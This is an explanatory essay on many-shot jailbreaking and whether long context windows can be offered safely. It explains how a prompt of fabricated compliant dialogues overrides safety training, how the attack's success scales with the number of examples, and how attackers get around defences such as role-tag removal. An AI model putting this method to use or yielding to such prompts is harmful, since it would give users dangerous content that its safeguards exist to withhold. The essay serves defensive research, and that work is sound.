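# Can long context windows be offered without opening attacks like many-shot jailbreaking?

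## What many-shot jailbreaking is and what Anthropic reported in 2024

Many-shot jailbreaking is a method of getting a large language model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Someone fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests and puts the real request at the end. The method became widely known through *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a summary for general readers that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published on 2 April 2024. Anil, Durmus and colleagues ran the experiments and reported them in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, a paper for that year's NeurIPS machine-learning conference.

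Researchers already knew about short versions of the attack, and safety-trained models mostly resisted them. The long version requires a very long prompt, and models had only just begun to accept prompts of that length in 2024.

### Context windows, shots and safety training

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. Everything the model is given to answer a question has to fit in this window, including the developer's instructions, any documents the user has pasted in, the conversation so far and the question.

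At the start of 2023, a typical context window was about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024, Anthropic noted, some models had windows of 1,000,000 tokens or more, enough for several long novels, and Anil and colleagues put the top of the range at 10 million. Since then, the maximum window size has changed less than the price and availability of windows below that maximum. In March 2026, going by the date of a blog post about the change (Willison, 2026), Anthropic announced in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* that it would charge the same rate per token across the whole million-token window.

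A million tokens is still the standard context window among the big developers in December 2026. The largest OpenAI and Anthropic models accept no more than that, according to Dotson (2026), in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model...*, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, has the same limit. Smaller companies offer larger windows. Subquadratic, an American start-up, put a model with a 4-million-token window on general sale on 2 December. The largest window open to the public appears to be 10 million tokens, which the South African start-up Refiant has offered since July, as Gibson (2026) reported in *SA's Refiant debuts long-context AI models*.

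People pay for long context windows because much useful work depends on large bodies of material. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) lists typical examples: a whole software repository, years of a company's filings, and the full record of what an AI agent has done so far on a long task. With a smaller window, someone has to choose in advance which passages to give the model, and may leave out an important one.

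Long windows also make room for examples. Suppose a company wants a model to sort customer messages into the company's own categories. It can put a few dozen messages into the prompt, each with its correct category, followed by a new message without one. The model will usually pick up the scheme and apply it. This is in-context learning, in which the model learns a task or pattern from the prompt alone, with no change to its weights (the numbers set in training that store what it has learned). Each example, a question with its answer, is called a "shot". More shots generally help, and Anil and colleagues cite other research from the same period in which the gains often began to tail off only after very many examples.

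Safety training, by contrast, does change the weights. After its first training on large amounts of text, a model will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good responses, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own responses and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Among other things, the model learns to refuse harmful requests, so the tendency to refuse is already in the weights before a user types anything. Many-shot jailbreaking uses examples in the prompt to counteract that tendency.

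### What the attack does

As Anthropic describes it, a many-shot jailbreaking prompt contains a made-up dialogue in which an AI assistant readily answers a user's series of harmful questions, followed by the question the attacker wants answered. If the dialogue has only one or a handful of these exchanges, the model will probably decline because of its safety training, but with a very large number (Anthropic tested up to 256), it tends to answer as the fictional assistant did.

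Anthropic decided to publish the attack partly because it is so simple that others would probably have found it soon, given how much attention long context windows were getting. The company had already briefed other developers and academic researchers in confidence and put some mitigations on its own systems. It also thought that the models of the day did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks, so it was better to work on the problem in 2024 than later.

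### The experiments

All the models in these experiments are now several generations old, so the figures are best read as history. Anil and colleagues did most of the work on Claude 2.0, which Anthropic released in 2023, and they tried three kinds of task. The first was a set of plainly harmful requests in four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and regulated content such as drugs and gambling. The second was a set of yes-or-no questions from a personality test for traits like psychopathy, where the "harmful" answer is the one a malevolent person would give. In the third, the questions were innocent, and the model misbehaved by insulting the user in its reply.

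A separate program judged whether each response was a refusal. The attack had no effect on Claude 2.0 with five shots but worked consistently with 256. On the personality questions and the insults, the model adopted the bad behaviour almost completely. On the harmful requests, the most serious of the three categories, the share of harmful answers was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens, the longest prompts tested, so the experiment did not show where, or whether, it would level off.

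The researchers put the personality questions to five models from four developers: Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral 7B. Around 128 shots were enough for all of them to adopt the harmful behaviour. The researchers left out Google's models because Google did not give outsiders the probabilities that the analysis required. This comparison across companies is based on yes-or-no answers about personality, which are very different from instructions for a weapon.

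To check the main result, a separate part of the team used its own code to run the attack on Claude 2.0 with HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for comparing jailbreaks. Many-shot jailbreaking had a higher attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer) than any other technique in the benchmark, in some cases by a wide margin.

### The law behind the numbers

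Counting harmful answers can miss an attack's early progress. If a model's chance of complying rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a test with a few hundred requests will probably produce no harmful answers in either case. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured negative log-likelihood. They took the probability that the model assigned to a harmful answer they already had, given the prompt, then took its natural logarithm and reversed the sign. An answer that the model is certain to give scores 0, one with an even chance scores about 0.7, and one with a one-in-a-thousand chance scores about 6.9. As the attack becomes more effective, the harmful answer becomes more likely and its score falls.

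The scores for full-length answers run into the hundreds because the probability of a long text is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. A high score on these answers does not mean the model is safe, since it might well give a different harmful answer. The scores become informative when compared across different numbers of shots.

It moves in a regular way. Averaged over many requests, the score after n shots fits this formula:

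NLL(n) = C × n^(−α) + K

C determines how high the score starts. At one shot, n^(−α) equals 1 and the score is C + K, so a large C means the model resists well when the prompt contains few examples. The exponent α (alpha) determines how quickly more shots reduce that resistance; if α were zero, they would have no effect. K is a floor that the score approaches but never passes, however many shots there are. If K is well above zero, the attack can achieve only so much, even in an endless prompt.

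Some invented numbers show how this behaves. Take C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, and consider a single short answer:

| Shots | Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4.0 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2.0 | 14% |
| 64 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% |

Every fourfold increase in shots halves the score. The score in the middle column falls smoothly, while the probability in the right-hand column rises from almost zero to more than half. An attack can therefore look harmless at five shots and dependable at 256 without any sudden change in how the model works. Doubling C to 16 would make the attacker use four times as many shots to reach the same probability, 1,024 instead of 256. Setting K to 1 would keep the probability below 37% however many shots the attacker used.

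Researchers usually draw the relation on a log-log plot, where each step along either axis multiplies the quantity by a fixed amount. If K is zero, the formula becomes a straight line. The line's height at the left-hand edge, the intercept, reflects C, and its downward slope is α. Each doubling of the shots then cuts the score by the same proportion, whether the prompt has ten shots or a hundred. If K is above zero, the line bends and levels off. The results for all five models followed a straight line once the prompt held enough shots. A developer can therefore fit the line on short prompts and use it to estimate how long a prompt would have to be for the attack to succeed.

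### Why the results started a dispute

Anil and colleagues ran the same analysis on six harmless question sets, covering things like trivia, logical reasoning and common sense. The score for the right answer again fell along a power law as the number of examples grew. They took this as some evidence that the attack and ordinary in-context learning work through related mechanisms, and Anthropic's summary says the attack can be seen as a special case of in-context learning. Similar curves are only indirect evidence of what happens inside a model, so the paper concludes that if the same internal circuits are responsible for both, it may be hard to protect a model against the attack without damaging its ability to learn from examples.

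The researchers also attacked models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning, and fitted a separate power law to each. The larger models tended to have a larger α, meaning that they learned faster from the examples, including harmful ones, and so needed fewer of them before the attack worked. This is what one would expect if in-context learning drives the attack, since larger models are generally better at it, at least on some tasks. The pattern appeared on many tasks, though only within a single model family. Greater capability seemed to make the models more vulnerable, whereas developers normally hope it will make them easier to make safe. Anthropic found this particularly concerning because larger models could also do the most harm.

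Anthropic had tried two kinds of remedy by the time it published. Fine-tuning the model to refuse prompts that looked like the attack only delayed it, while altering the prompt before it reached the model worked better. A cruder option was to shorten the context window, which Anthropic called the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely. How short the window would have to be depends on the length of the examples. The attack worked on Llama 2 with brief personality questions and a window of only 4,096 tokens, so preventing it entirely would have required windows as small as those of early 2023, or smaller.

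Anthropic did not want to limit prompt length because users would lose the benefits of long inputs, and that loss would be greater now. Alex Whedon, Subquadratic's chief executive, told Dotson that the businesses his company works with typically keep their prompts to between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens. Whedon, who sells longer windows, considers this too little. But even these prompts are longer than any that Anil and colleagues used against Claude 2.0, so a limit low enough to block the attack would block them too.

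## The view that the attack cannot be separated from in-context learning

The philosopher Millière (2023) made the pessimistic case before Anthropic's report appeared. *The Alignment Problem in Context* argues that jailbreaks work because of in-context learning, the ability that makes language models useful. If that is right, developers cannot stop these attacks without severely undermining what the models can do. In Anthropic's report, Anil and colleagues are far more cautious and say only that protection "may prove challenging".

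The argument has four premises:

1. The attack works through in-context learning.
2. Safety training makes harmful behaviour less likely but does not erase it.
3. Enough evidence in the prompt can therefore bring the behaviour back.
4. Developers could remove this effect only by damaging learning that users want.

When Millière wrote about jailbreaks in general, GPT-4 accepted at most 32,000 tokens and Claude 2 at most 100,000. Millière already considered long windows a particular danger because they give an attacker room for more examples. Millière also argued, based on a theorem by a group of researchers in Israel, that better safety training only means the attacker needs a longer prompt.

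### The theorem

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. Before anyone enters a prompt, the bad source has a small weight w and the good source has the rest. (The paper's own symbol for the weight is α, but w avoids confusion with the exponent of the power law.)

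P = w × P_bad + (1 − w) × P_good

Safety training makes w smaller. A prompt then changes the odds of the bad source according to Bayes' rule, which multiplies the old odds by the probability that the bad source would produce the prompt, divided by the probability that the good source would. Text raises the odds a great deal if only the bad source would be likely to produce it, and leaves them unchanged if both sources would produce it equally often.

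The theorem needs three more quantities. Every sentence has a score for some behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the bad source's average score is never above γ, a negative number, whatever text comes first. β measures how different the two sources are: on average, each sentence from the bad source multiplies that source's odds by at least e^β. Finally, ε is a margin of error, as small as one likes. Wolf and colleagues proved that there is then a prompt of

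(1/β) × (log 1/w + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences that brings the model's average score below γ + ε, which is almost as bad as the bad source on its own.

Because w appears only inside a logarithm, making the bad source a thousand times rarer raises log 1/w by just 6.9, so the attacker needs 6.9/β more sentences. Making it a thousand times rarer again adds the same number. The usual extra precautions also only lengthen the prompt the attacker needs. A fixed safety instruction at the start of every conversation adds length roughly in proportion to its own, and generating n answers and keeping the best one adds (log n)/β sentences.

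Wolf and colleagues estimated that, for Meta's Llama models, log 1/w is between 18 and 30, which means a weight between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion, and β is between 5 and 20. Even the values hardest for an attacker, a log 1/w of 30 and a β of 5, give a prompt of only about seven sentences if ε is 0.1. The chat version of Llama 2 did adopt the unwanted behaviours after a few sentences. But those behaviours were a lack of agreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are very different from giving instructions for a weapon. The researchers also had to use separately fine-tuned models as stand-ins for the two sources, because nobody can extract them from a real model.

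### The Bayesian law

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to shots. In an invented example, the odds that a model will follow a harmful pattern start at one in a million, and each shot is twice as likely under the harmful pattern as under the ordinary one. Each shot then doubles the odds, and 20 doublings multiply them by about a million, so the odds are about even after 20 shots.

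If better safety training lowers the starting odds to one in a trillion, the model is a million times safer on short prompts, but the odds still become even at about 40 shots. If the shots are instead equally likely under both patterns, they carry no evidence, and the odds stay the same however long the prompt is. A developer can therefore try to lower the starting odds or weaken the evidence from each shot, but only the second approach could stop the attack at every length.

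The full law gives the probability of the next example after n examples of the same kind:

p(n) = (ρ₁ × a^(En+1) + ρ₂ × b^(En+1)) / (ρ₁ × a^(En) + ρ₂ × b^(En))

Here a is the probability of such an example under the pattern the prompt demonstrates, and b is its probability under the alternatives. The priors ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the weights of the pattern and the alternatives before the model has seen any examples, and E is how much the model learns from each example. With no examples, p is the average of a and b weighted by the priors. If a is larger than b, the terms with b become negligible as n grows, and p approaches a.

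Unlike the power law, this formula separates a model's starting point, or prior, from what it can do once it has recognised the pattern. Arora and colleagues used it to compare two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model had only its initial training on text, while Meta trained the instruct model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The tests included three sets of personality questions and a many-shot attack built on HarmBench. The instruct model had a lower prior for the harmful behaviours, but with enough examples both versions followed the harmful pattern. The researchers concluded that alignment had lowered the prior of harmful behaviour but had not changed how readily the model learns it from examples.

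This is the most direct evidence for the pessimistic view, but it depends on the choice of formula. Across seven instruction-tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian law fitted the results about as well as the power law (average error 0.163 against 0.168). Most differences between the formulas were not statistically significant. Because formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted equally well, Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models use Bayesian reasoning.

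### Whether the attack is in-context learning

The evidence for this view is still indirect. It includes the matching power laws, the faster learning of larger models, and an analysis by Anil and colleagues of induction heads, small circuits that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. In a simplified mathematical model, two mechanisms based on these circuits produced power laws like the ones in the experiments, but the researchers did not check whether real models use either mechanism. Two years later the mechanism was still unexplained, according to *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026), which treats the attack as a drift resembling fine-tuning.

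There is also evidence that something besides in-context learning contributes to the attack. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that refusals in some open models weaken as the prompt gets longer, even when the added text is harmless. The models cannot have learned harmful compliance from that text, because it contains no examples of it.

Other tests suggest the effect of length varies widely between models. In *LongSafety* (2025), a benchmark for safety in long prompts, the Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the text grew. GPT-4o became much less safe with the first 500 words or so and then hardly changed. In tests on AI agents in *When Refusals Fail* (2025), refusal rates rose and fell unpredictably as researchers lengthened the prompt, but GPT-5 kept refusing at a very high rate throughout.

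GPT-5's result shows that a model can read long prompts without this weakness, so whatever part of the attack's success comes from length alone is separable from the usefulness of long windows. The part that comes from harmful examples may not be. The GPT-5 and GPT-4o results don't test that part, because the added text did not show an assistant complying with harmful requests.

### What safety training leaves behind

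Millière relied on research suggesting that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers from its prompt but leaves the underlying abilities in place, so examples in the prompt can recover them. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) similarly argue that most current safety training makes harmful outputs less likely, but any output that was possible before remains possible. Their experiments add little support, because they counted harmful answers by searching for keywords.

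Taken literally, the claim is almost trivial, because a standard language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so no text is strictly impossible. The theorem of Wolf and colleagues requires much more than a nonzero probability. The bad source must keep behaving badly after any prompt and stay distinguishable from the good source as the prompt grows. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a harmful sentence does not amount to such a source. Whether safety-trained models contain one is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between insults, which are common on the internet, and rare technical knowledge.

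Arora and colleagues found that, at least in toy models, enough fine-tuning can make a suppressed behaviour much harder to bring back with examples in the prompt. They trained small models from scratch on artificial text from five statistical sources, then fine-tuned them on text from only one of the five. A little fine-tuning changed the models' priors but left their knowledge of the other sources intact, so examples could still bring those sources back. Past a certain amount of fine-tuning, the prior shifted abruptly to the favoured source and the others became much harder to recover. Larger models needed more fine-tuning to reach this point.

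They also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. It altered the models' knowledge more than ordinary fine-tuning did, but it also made text from the favoured source less likely, which is the kind of damage the pessimists expect. For real models, Arora and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may fall short because developers still use so little computing power on it compared with the initial training. If so, the second premise is true of current training practice but might become false if a developer used far more computing power on instruction tuning. It is hard to say how much a modern model would need, because the largest toy model had only 114 million parameters.

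Wolf and colleagues measured a β about five times as high for the safety-trained Llama 2 as for the version without safety training. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct from good behaviour, so that each bad sentence in a prompt has a greater effect.

### Whether enough evidence fits in the window

The theorem guarantees that a long enough prompt exists, but that prompt may be longer than a real model accepts. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that limiting prompt length may work as a guardrail in theory, since a better-aligned model needs a longer prompt to undo its alignment. They estimate that a few sentences are enough, in which case no practical limit would help. But their estimates assume that every sentence adds at least a fixed amount of evidence, which shots do not seem to do.

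Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested a Bayesian model in which later shots count for less than earlier ones. In this model the logarithm of the odds after N shots is

b + g × N^(1−d)

where b is the logarithm of the starting odds, g is the weight of the first shot, and d is a discount between 0 and 1. With d at zero, every shot counts equally, as in the illustration above. The researchers fitted the formula to the answers of Llama 3.1 8B on five sets of yes-or-no personality questions. On data that they had kept out of the fitting, its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. It also predicted how many shots would tip the model from one behaviour to the other, with a correlation of 0.97. Two other models of similar size served as a check. All of this concerns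 average answers to very simple questions.

They could also move the tipping point without changing the prompt by using activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. In their formula, steering changes only the starting odds. When they steered the model away from a bad personality, it took more shots to produce the same change in behaviour.

If the discount d is 0.5 and the first shot still doubles the odds, a model with starting odds of one in a million reaches even odds at about 400 shots instead of 20. With starting odds of one in a trillion, it takes about 1,600. Doubling the logarithm of the starting odds now quadruples the number of shots needed, so safety training gives more protection than it would without the discount.

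The strength of that protection depends on the length of the context window. If we assume for illustration that each shot takes 300 tokens, 1,600 shots take up 480,000 tokens, which is more than Claude 2 could accept in 2023 but less than half of today's standard window. Starting odds of one in a trillion trillion would require about 6,400 shots, or 1.9 million tokens. That is too long for a million-token window but fits into the 10-million-token windows already on sale. So the third premise can be false for a given model and behaviour, then become true when the developer lengthens the window.

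### What users would lose

Millière points out that before large language models, developers had to fine-tune a separate model for each task, such as translating, summarising or sorting text, to get good results. In-context learning made most of that fine-tuning unnecessary, and long windows have extended what in-context learning can do. Kim and colleagues cite studies that used as many as 2,000 examples, or prompts of up to a million tokens, and found that performance kept improving.

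Many of these uses require the examples to override a habit from training. In a harmless case, Bigelow and colleagues gave the model sentences from financial news to label as positive, neutral or negative, but swapped the meanings of the labels. Given enough examples, the model stopped using the words in their normal sense, and the same formula described the change. A company whose categories clash with everyday usage needs a model that can do this. If a developer made the model ignore any examples that contradict its training, the attack would fail, but the company's prompt would stop working too.

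This supports the fourth premise, but only against crude remedies. The two cases follow the same curve, but a model need not treat them alike. A request to relabel financial news differs in content from a request for help with a weapon, and a model that can tell them apart could in principle keep learning from the first kind of example while ignoring the second. There is a hint of this in Arora and colleagues' comparison, where the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B learned better from examples overall than the base version, except on the HarmBench attack. Further training had improved useful learning without a matching increase in harmful compliance, although enough examples still brought the compliance back.

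No one has yet proved that many-shot attacks cannot be separated from in-context learning. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) derives a trade-off between safety and usefulness, but for jailbreaks in general and only under certain conditions. Millière, who holds the strong form of the view, allowed that the link between in-context learning and jailbreaks might be contingent and disappear beyond a certain model size. In 2023 Millière saw no compelling evidence that it would, and results for the larger Claude 2.0 models a year later suggested that it would not.

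## The view that training can make the model resist

Anthropic tried training first, with discouraging results. Anil and colleagues measured how the attack's power law changed during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the two stages of ordinary safety training. Both stages raised the intercept, so a harmful answer became less likely when the prompt held few examples. But neither made the slope shallower, so adding examples kept weakening the model's resistance at the same rate.

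The team then trained on the attack itself, fine-tuning a model on many-shot prompts of up to ten shots, each paired with a harmless response. In tests with up to 30 shots, the intercept had gone up but the slope had barely changed. Reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude 2.0 model, again with attacks of up to ten shots, had the same result, even when attacks made up as much as half of the training prompts. Neither method noticeably raised the floor, K.

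In another test, after enough supervised fine-tuning, examples of good behaviour in the prompt no longer made good behaviour more likely, because the model already behaved that way without them. Examples of bad behaviour still had the same effect as before. This suggests the model had learned to give the right answers without learning to ignore bad examples. Anil and colleagues did not rule out that a different kind of training could work better, but they expected it would be hard to avoid unwanted side effects.

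### What a higher intercept is worth

With K at zero, the power law gives the number of shots, n, that an attacker needs to bring the negative log-likelihood down to a threshold t:

n = (C / t)^(1/α)

Doubling C therefore multiplies the number of shots by 2^(1/α), which is 4 if α is 0.5 but 1,024 if α is 0.1. The benefit of raising the intercept depends on the slope, α, which the training does not change. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to have a larger α, so they would benefit less.

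Changing the slope has a much bigger effect. With C at 8 and α at 0.5, as in the invented example earlier, an attacker needs 64 shots to reach a score of 1. Halving α squares that number, to 4,096, and lowering α to 0.1 raises it to more than a billion.

These figures assume that the power law is correct. Under the Bayesian law, doubling the model's initial resistance (the logarithm of the odds against the harmful pattern) only doubles the number of shots an attack needs. Since neither formula clearly fits the measurements better, a developer who has raised the intercept can't be sure how much protection this adds.

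A developer, though, needs protection only up to the end of the context window. Suppose an attack takes 64 shots of 300 tokens each. To push it out of a million-token window, the developer would have to raise C about sevenfold if α is 0.5, but only by about 50% if α is 0.1. Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might be enough for a model with a limited window, but they point out that attackers can combine many-shot jailbreaking with other techniques, which lowers the intercept again and shortens the prompt they need. A developer who relies on the intercept must therefore leave a margin for undiscovered techniques, and a larger one each time the window grows.

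### A flatter slope in a small model

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got a different result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and combined fine-tuning with a change to the incoming prompt. Panickssery had also worked on the Anthropic study.

The change concerns role tags, the markers that show a chat model which turns come from the user and which from the assistant. Developers train a model to treat text with the assistant's tag as its own. A company that hosts a model can delete these tags from anything a user sends, so a made-up dialogue no longer looks like a record of the model's earlier replies. The attacker then has to use improvised labels.

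Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot attacks that ended with a proper response. In these attacks, the fictional assistant either answered harmful questions or insulted the user. Half of the attacks used real role tags and half used improvised labels. The other examples were ordinary conversations and some number-sequence puzzles meant to preserve the model's ability to learn from examples.

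The researchers tested with new examples of both kinds of attack and two further collections of harmful questions not used in training. They ran 100 attacks on each collection, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether the replies were appropriate. The table averages the two judges' figures for the longest prompts, usually 48 shots.

| Appropriate replies | Original model | Role tags removed | Fine-tuned | Both |
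|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source as training | 55% | 99% | 98% | 97.5% |
| Harmful questions, second collection | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, third collection | 78.5% | 100% | 96% | 99.5% |
| Insults | 3.5% | 36.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The few failures that remained after fine-tuning had little to do with the shots. On the first collection, the judges rated only 96% to 98% of the fine-tuned model's replies as appropriate even when the prompt contained no shots.

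Fine-tuning also changed the slopes. On three of the four collections, the fine-tuned model's line was flat or rose slightly, so extra shots did not help the attacker. On the first collection, the line still fell, but only half as steeply as when the researchers removed role tags without fine-tuning.

In the table, removing role tags does slightly better than fine-tuning on all three sets of harmful questions but much worse on insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the method worked partly because the model was too weak to make sense of the improvised labels in some attacks. A larger model would probably make better sense of them. Anil and colleagues had found that changing the labels altered the intercept but not the slope, and that with enough examples a model comes to represent substitute labels internally much like the real ones. The method also requires someone to control what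 reaches the model, which a developer cannot do once people have downloaded the weights and run it themselves. Those people can also undo fine-tuning, but fine-tuning works without anyone controlling the input.

The researchers also tried using activation steering to help the model distinguish the user's text from its own. Every version either did too little to stop the attack or disrupted both the attack and ordinary learning from examples. The pessimists predict this trade-off, but fine-tuning seemed to avoid it.

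### What the fine-tuning cost

Ackerman and Panickssery tested for over-refusal with 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that sound harmful. The fine-tuned model refused fewer of the harmless requests than the original model did, and at least as many of the harmful ones.

They tested in-context learning with a parity task. Each example paired a string of 16 ones and zeros with a string of "odds" and "evens", and the prompt contained no instructions, so the model had to work out the rule from up to 64 examples. The two versions did about equally well. On MT-Bench, a standard conversation test that GPT-4 marks out of ten, the average score fell from 7.85 to 7.73, a difference that chance could easily explain.

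The only clear drawback appeared in long, harmless chats. When the judges saw replies from both versions side by side, they preferred the original model's in 52% to 59% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 18% to 23%. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. When the judges rated each reply on its own, their scores for appropriateness did not differ significantly between the two versions. The researchers suspect that training on more ordinary conversations, and more varied ones, would reduce the problem.

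These results count against the claim that developers can remove the attack only by damaging learning that users want. After fine-tuning, harmful examples had lost most of their effect, while harmless examples still worked. But the parity task is an easy case, because it does not conflict with the model's safety training and the fine-tuning data included similar number puzzles. A moderation team might need a model to learn from hundreds of abusive messages, each with the correct label, and a company might need one to override the usual meaning of a word. The researchers tested neither kind of prompt, though a model that has learned to discount examples would be most likely to fail on them.

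### Whether the protection reaches the end of the window

Ackerman and Panickssery think their fine-tuning flattened the slope, where Anthropic's had not, because their training data included attacks with improvised labels. They report that without such attacks in the data, the model did not generalise beyond its training set.

The length of the training attacks also differed. Anthropic trained on up to ten shots and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 shots of harmful questions and 65 of insults, but tested on no more than 48, so they never tried an attack longer than the ones the model had trained on. Their result therefore also fits a much less encouraging explanation, that training protects a model at the lengths it covers and not far beyond them.

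They stopped there because they took the model's context window to be 8,192 tokens, which was the limit for the original Llama 3. Meta gives the Llama 3.1 models a window of 128,000 tokens. This matters for the one collection where the slope still fell. The researchers projected that attacks on it would start to work again at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens, which they described as four times the length of the window but is actually a quarter of it.

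The projection is also very rough. Given the reported margin of error for the slope, the danger point could be anywhere from about 200 to about 2,200 shots, or 25,000 to 275,000 tokens. Only the upper part of that range exceeds a 128,000-token window, and all of it fits easily in a million-token window.

There was no downward slope to project on the other three collections. Ackerman and Panickssery concede that one might appear in longer prompts, but note that Anthropic saw no change in slope as it increased the number of shots into the hundreds. But Anthropic's models had not had this kind of fine-tuning, so their slopes are a poor guide to how slopes behave after it. Ackerman and Panickssery add that training on longer attacks might solve the problem if it arose. This is plausible, though each training example would then need far more computing power.

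Some theoretical work suggests that training may not need such long examples. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) studies a different attack, which adds a specially constructed string to the end of a harmful request. Its main result is that the training strings need to grow only with the square root of the length of the strings the model has to resist. The paper also reports experiments on five models. It is unclear whether anything similar holds for shots. If it did, and ignoring constants, ten-shot training should have protected Anthropic's model up to about 100 shots, but the slope was still there at 30 shots.

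### Meta's version

Meta had already used a similar remedy on a larger scale. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes fine-tuning on examples in which the model behaves safely despite unsafe demonstrations in the prompt. Meta reported that this effectively neutralised even 256-shot attacks, with little or no effect on false refusals and most measures of helpfulness.

The published comparison covers only the largest model, with 405 billion parameters. That model beat one competitor on both safety and false refusals, and was much safer than another but refused more harmless requests. Meta does not name the competitors and acknowledges that outsiders cannot reproduce the figures because the benchmarks are internal. Meta also gives no slope, so readers cannot tell how the protection changes with length. Ackerman and Panickssery's figures imply 125 tokens per shot. At that rate, a 128,000-token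 window would hold about 1,000 shots, four times as many as Meta mentions.

Results from outside Meta are less reassuring. Ackerman and Panickssery started from a model that had already gone through Meta's safety training, yet at 48 shots it gave inappropriate replies to almost half of the first set of harmful questions. Arora and colleagues also brought back harmful behaviour in the same model with enough examples. In Kim and colleagues' plainest setting, by contrast, Llama 3.1 8B gave almost no harmful answers at any length, though the 70B version gave them 78% of the time at the largest number of shots.

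Meta's training may have worked better on some sizes of model than on others, or it may work only on attacks that resemble the ones in its training data. Meta may not have trained against insults, on which the 8B model failed almost completely.

### Reasoning before answering

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, may resist the attack for a different reason. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) of OpenAI tested the company's first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. OpenAI had not trained either model to resist many-shot attacks, and the researchers varied only how much computing power the models spent on reasoning.

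In many of the tests, the model received a mathematics problem and an instruction to ignore a marked part of the prompt. The researchers filled that part with examples of wrong answers, such as answering 42 every time. Longer attacks worked better, but for an attack of any given length, the success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned more. When the examples showed the correct answer multiplied by seven, the attack also failed with very little reasoning, apparently because the model could not follow the pattern.

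The results on harmful requests were less clear. The attack succeeded less than 5% of the time on the original requests and up to 25% of the time on a reworded set, where more reasoning brought no obvious improvement. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, since people often disagree about whether a particular answer breaks the rules. More reasoning helps a model apply a clear rule but does not resolve what a vague one means. The mathematics tests were also unusually favourable because the prompt identified the text to ignore. Real prompts seldom do this, and a company that supplies examples wants the model to follow them.

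Still, this evidence counts against the pessimists, who assume that a model which can learn a pattern from its prompt will also act on it. A reasoning model may be able to recognise the pattern, compare it with its instructions and decline to follow it, with no loss of in-context learning. More reasoning also generally improves performance on ordinary tasks, so the added resistance takes more time and computing power but does not require a less capable model.

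A follow-up, *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), found similar benefits in smaller open models against two other kinds of attack: instructions hidden in material the model reads, and attempts to extract secret information. But if attackers could read the models' reasoning, more reasoning made the models less robust.

### Tests of current models

The most recent evidence on training comes from attacks other than many-shot jailbreaking. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, against automated attackers, which are models that search for successful jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted jailbreaks better than earlier models did, including jailbreaks from attackers not used in its training, while refusing fewer harmless requests. This is good evidence that training against some attacks can protect a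 model against others without making it overcautious.

However, the card's jailbreak section reports no many-shot test. It covers a fixed set of difficult prompts, as well as multi-turn conversations in which an attacker adapts to the model's replies. The model writes its own replies in those conversations, so if it refuses at the start, the context contains its refusals. A many-shot prompt instead fills the context with compliant replies that the model never wrote. Without a test that varies the number of shots, people outside the company can't tell whether the new training lowered the slope or only raised the intercept.

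OpenAI ran these tests on the model alone and uses further safeguards, including classifiers, in its products. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model that the company releases in two forms, with additional safeguards on Fable, the form for general use.

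## The view that safeguards around the model can contain the attack

Training has to teach one model both to learn from examples and to disregard some of them. A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and add a separate component that checks its inputs or outputs.

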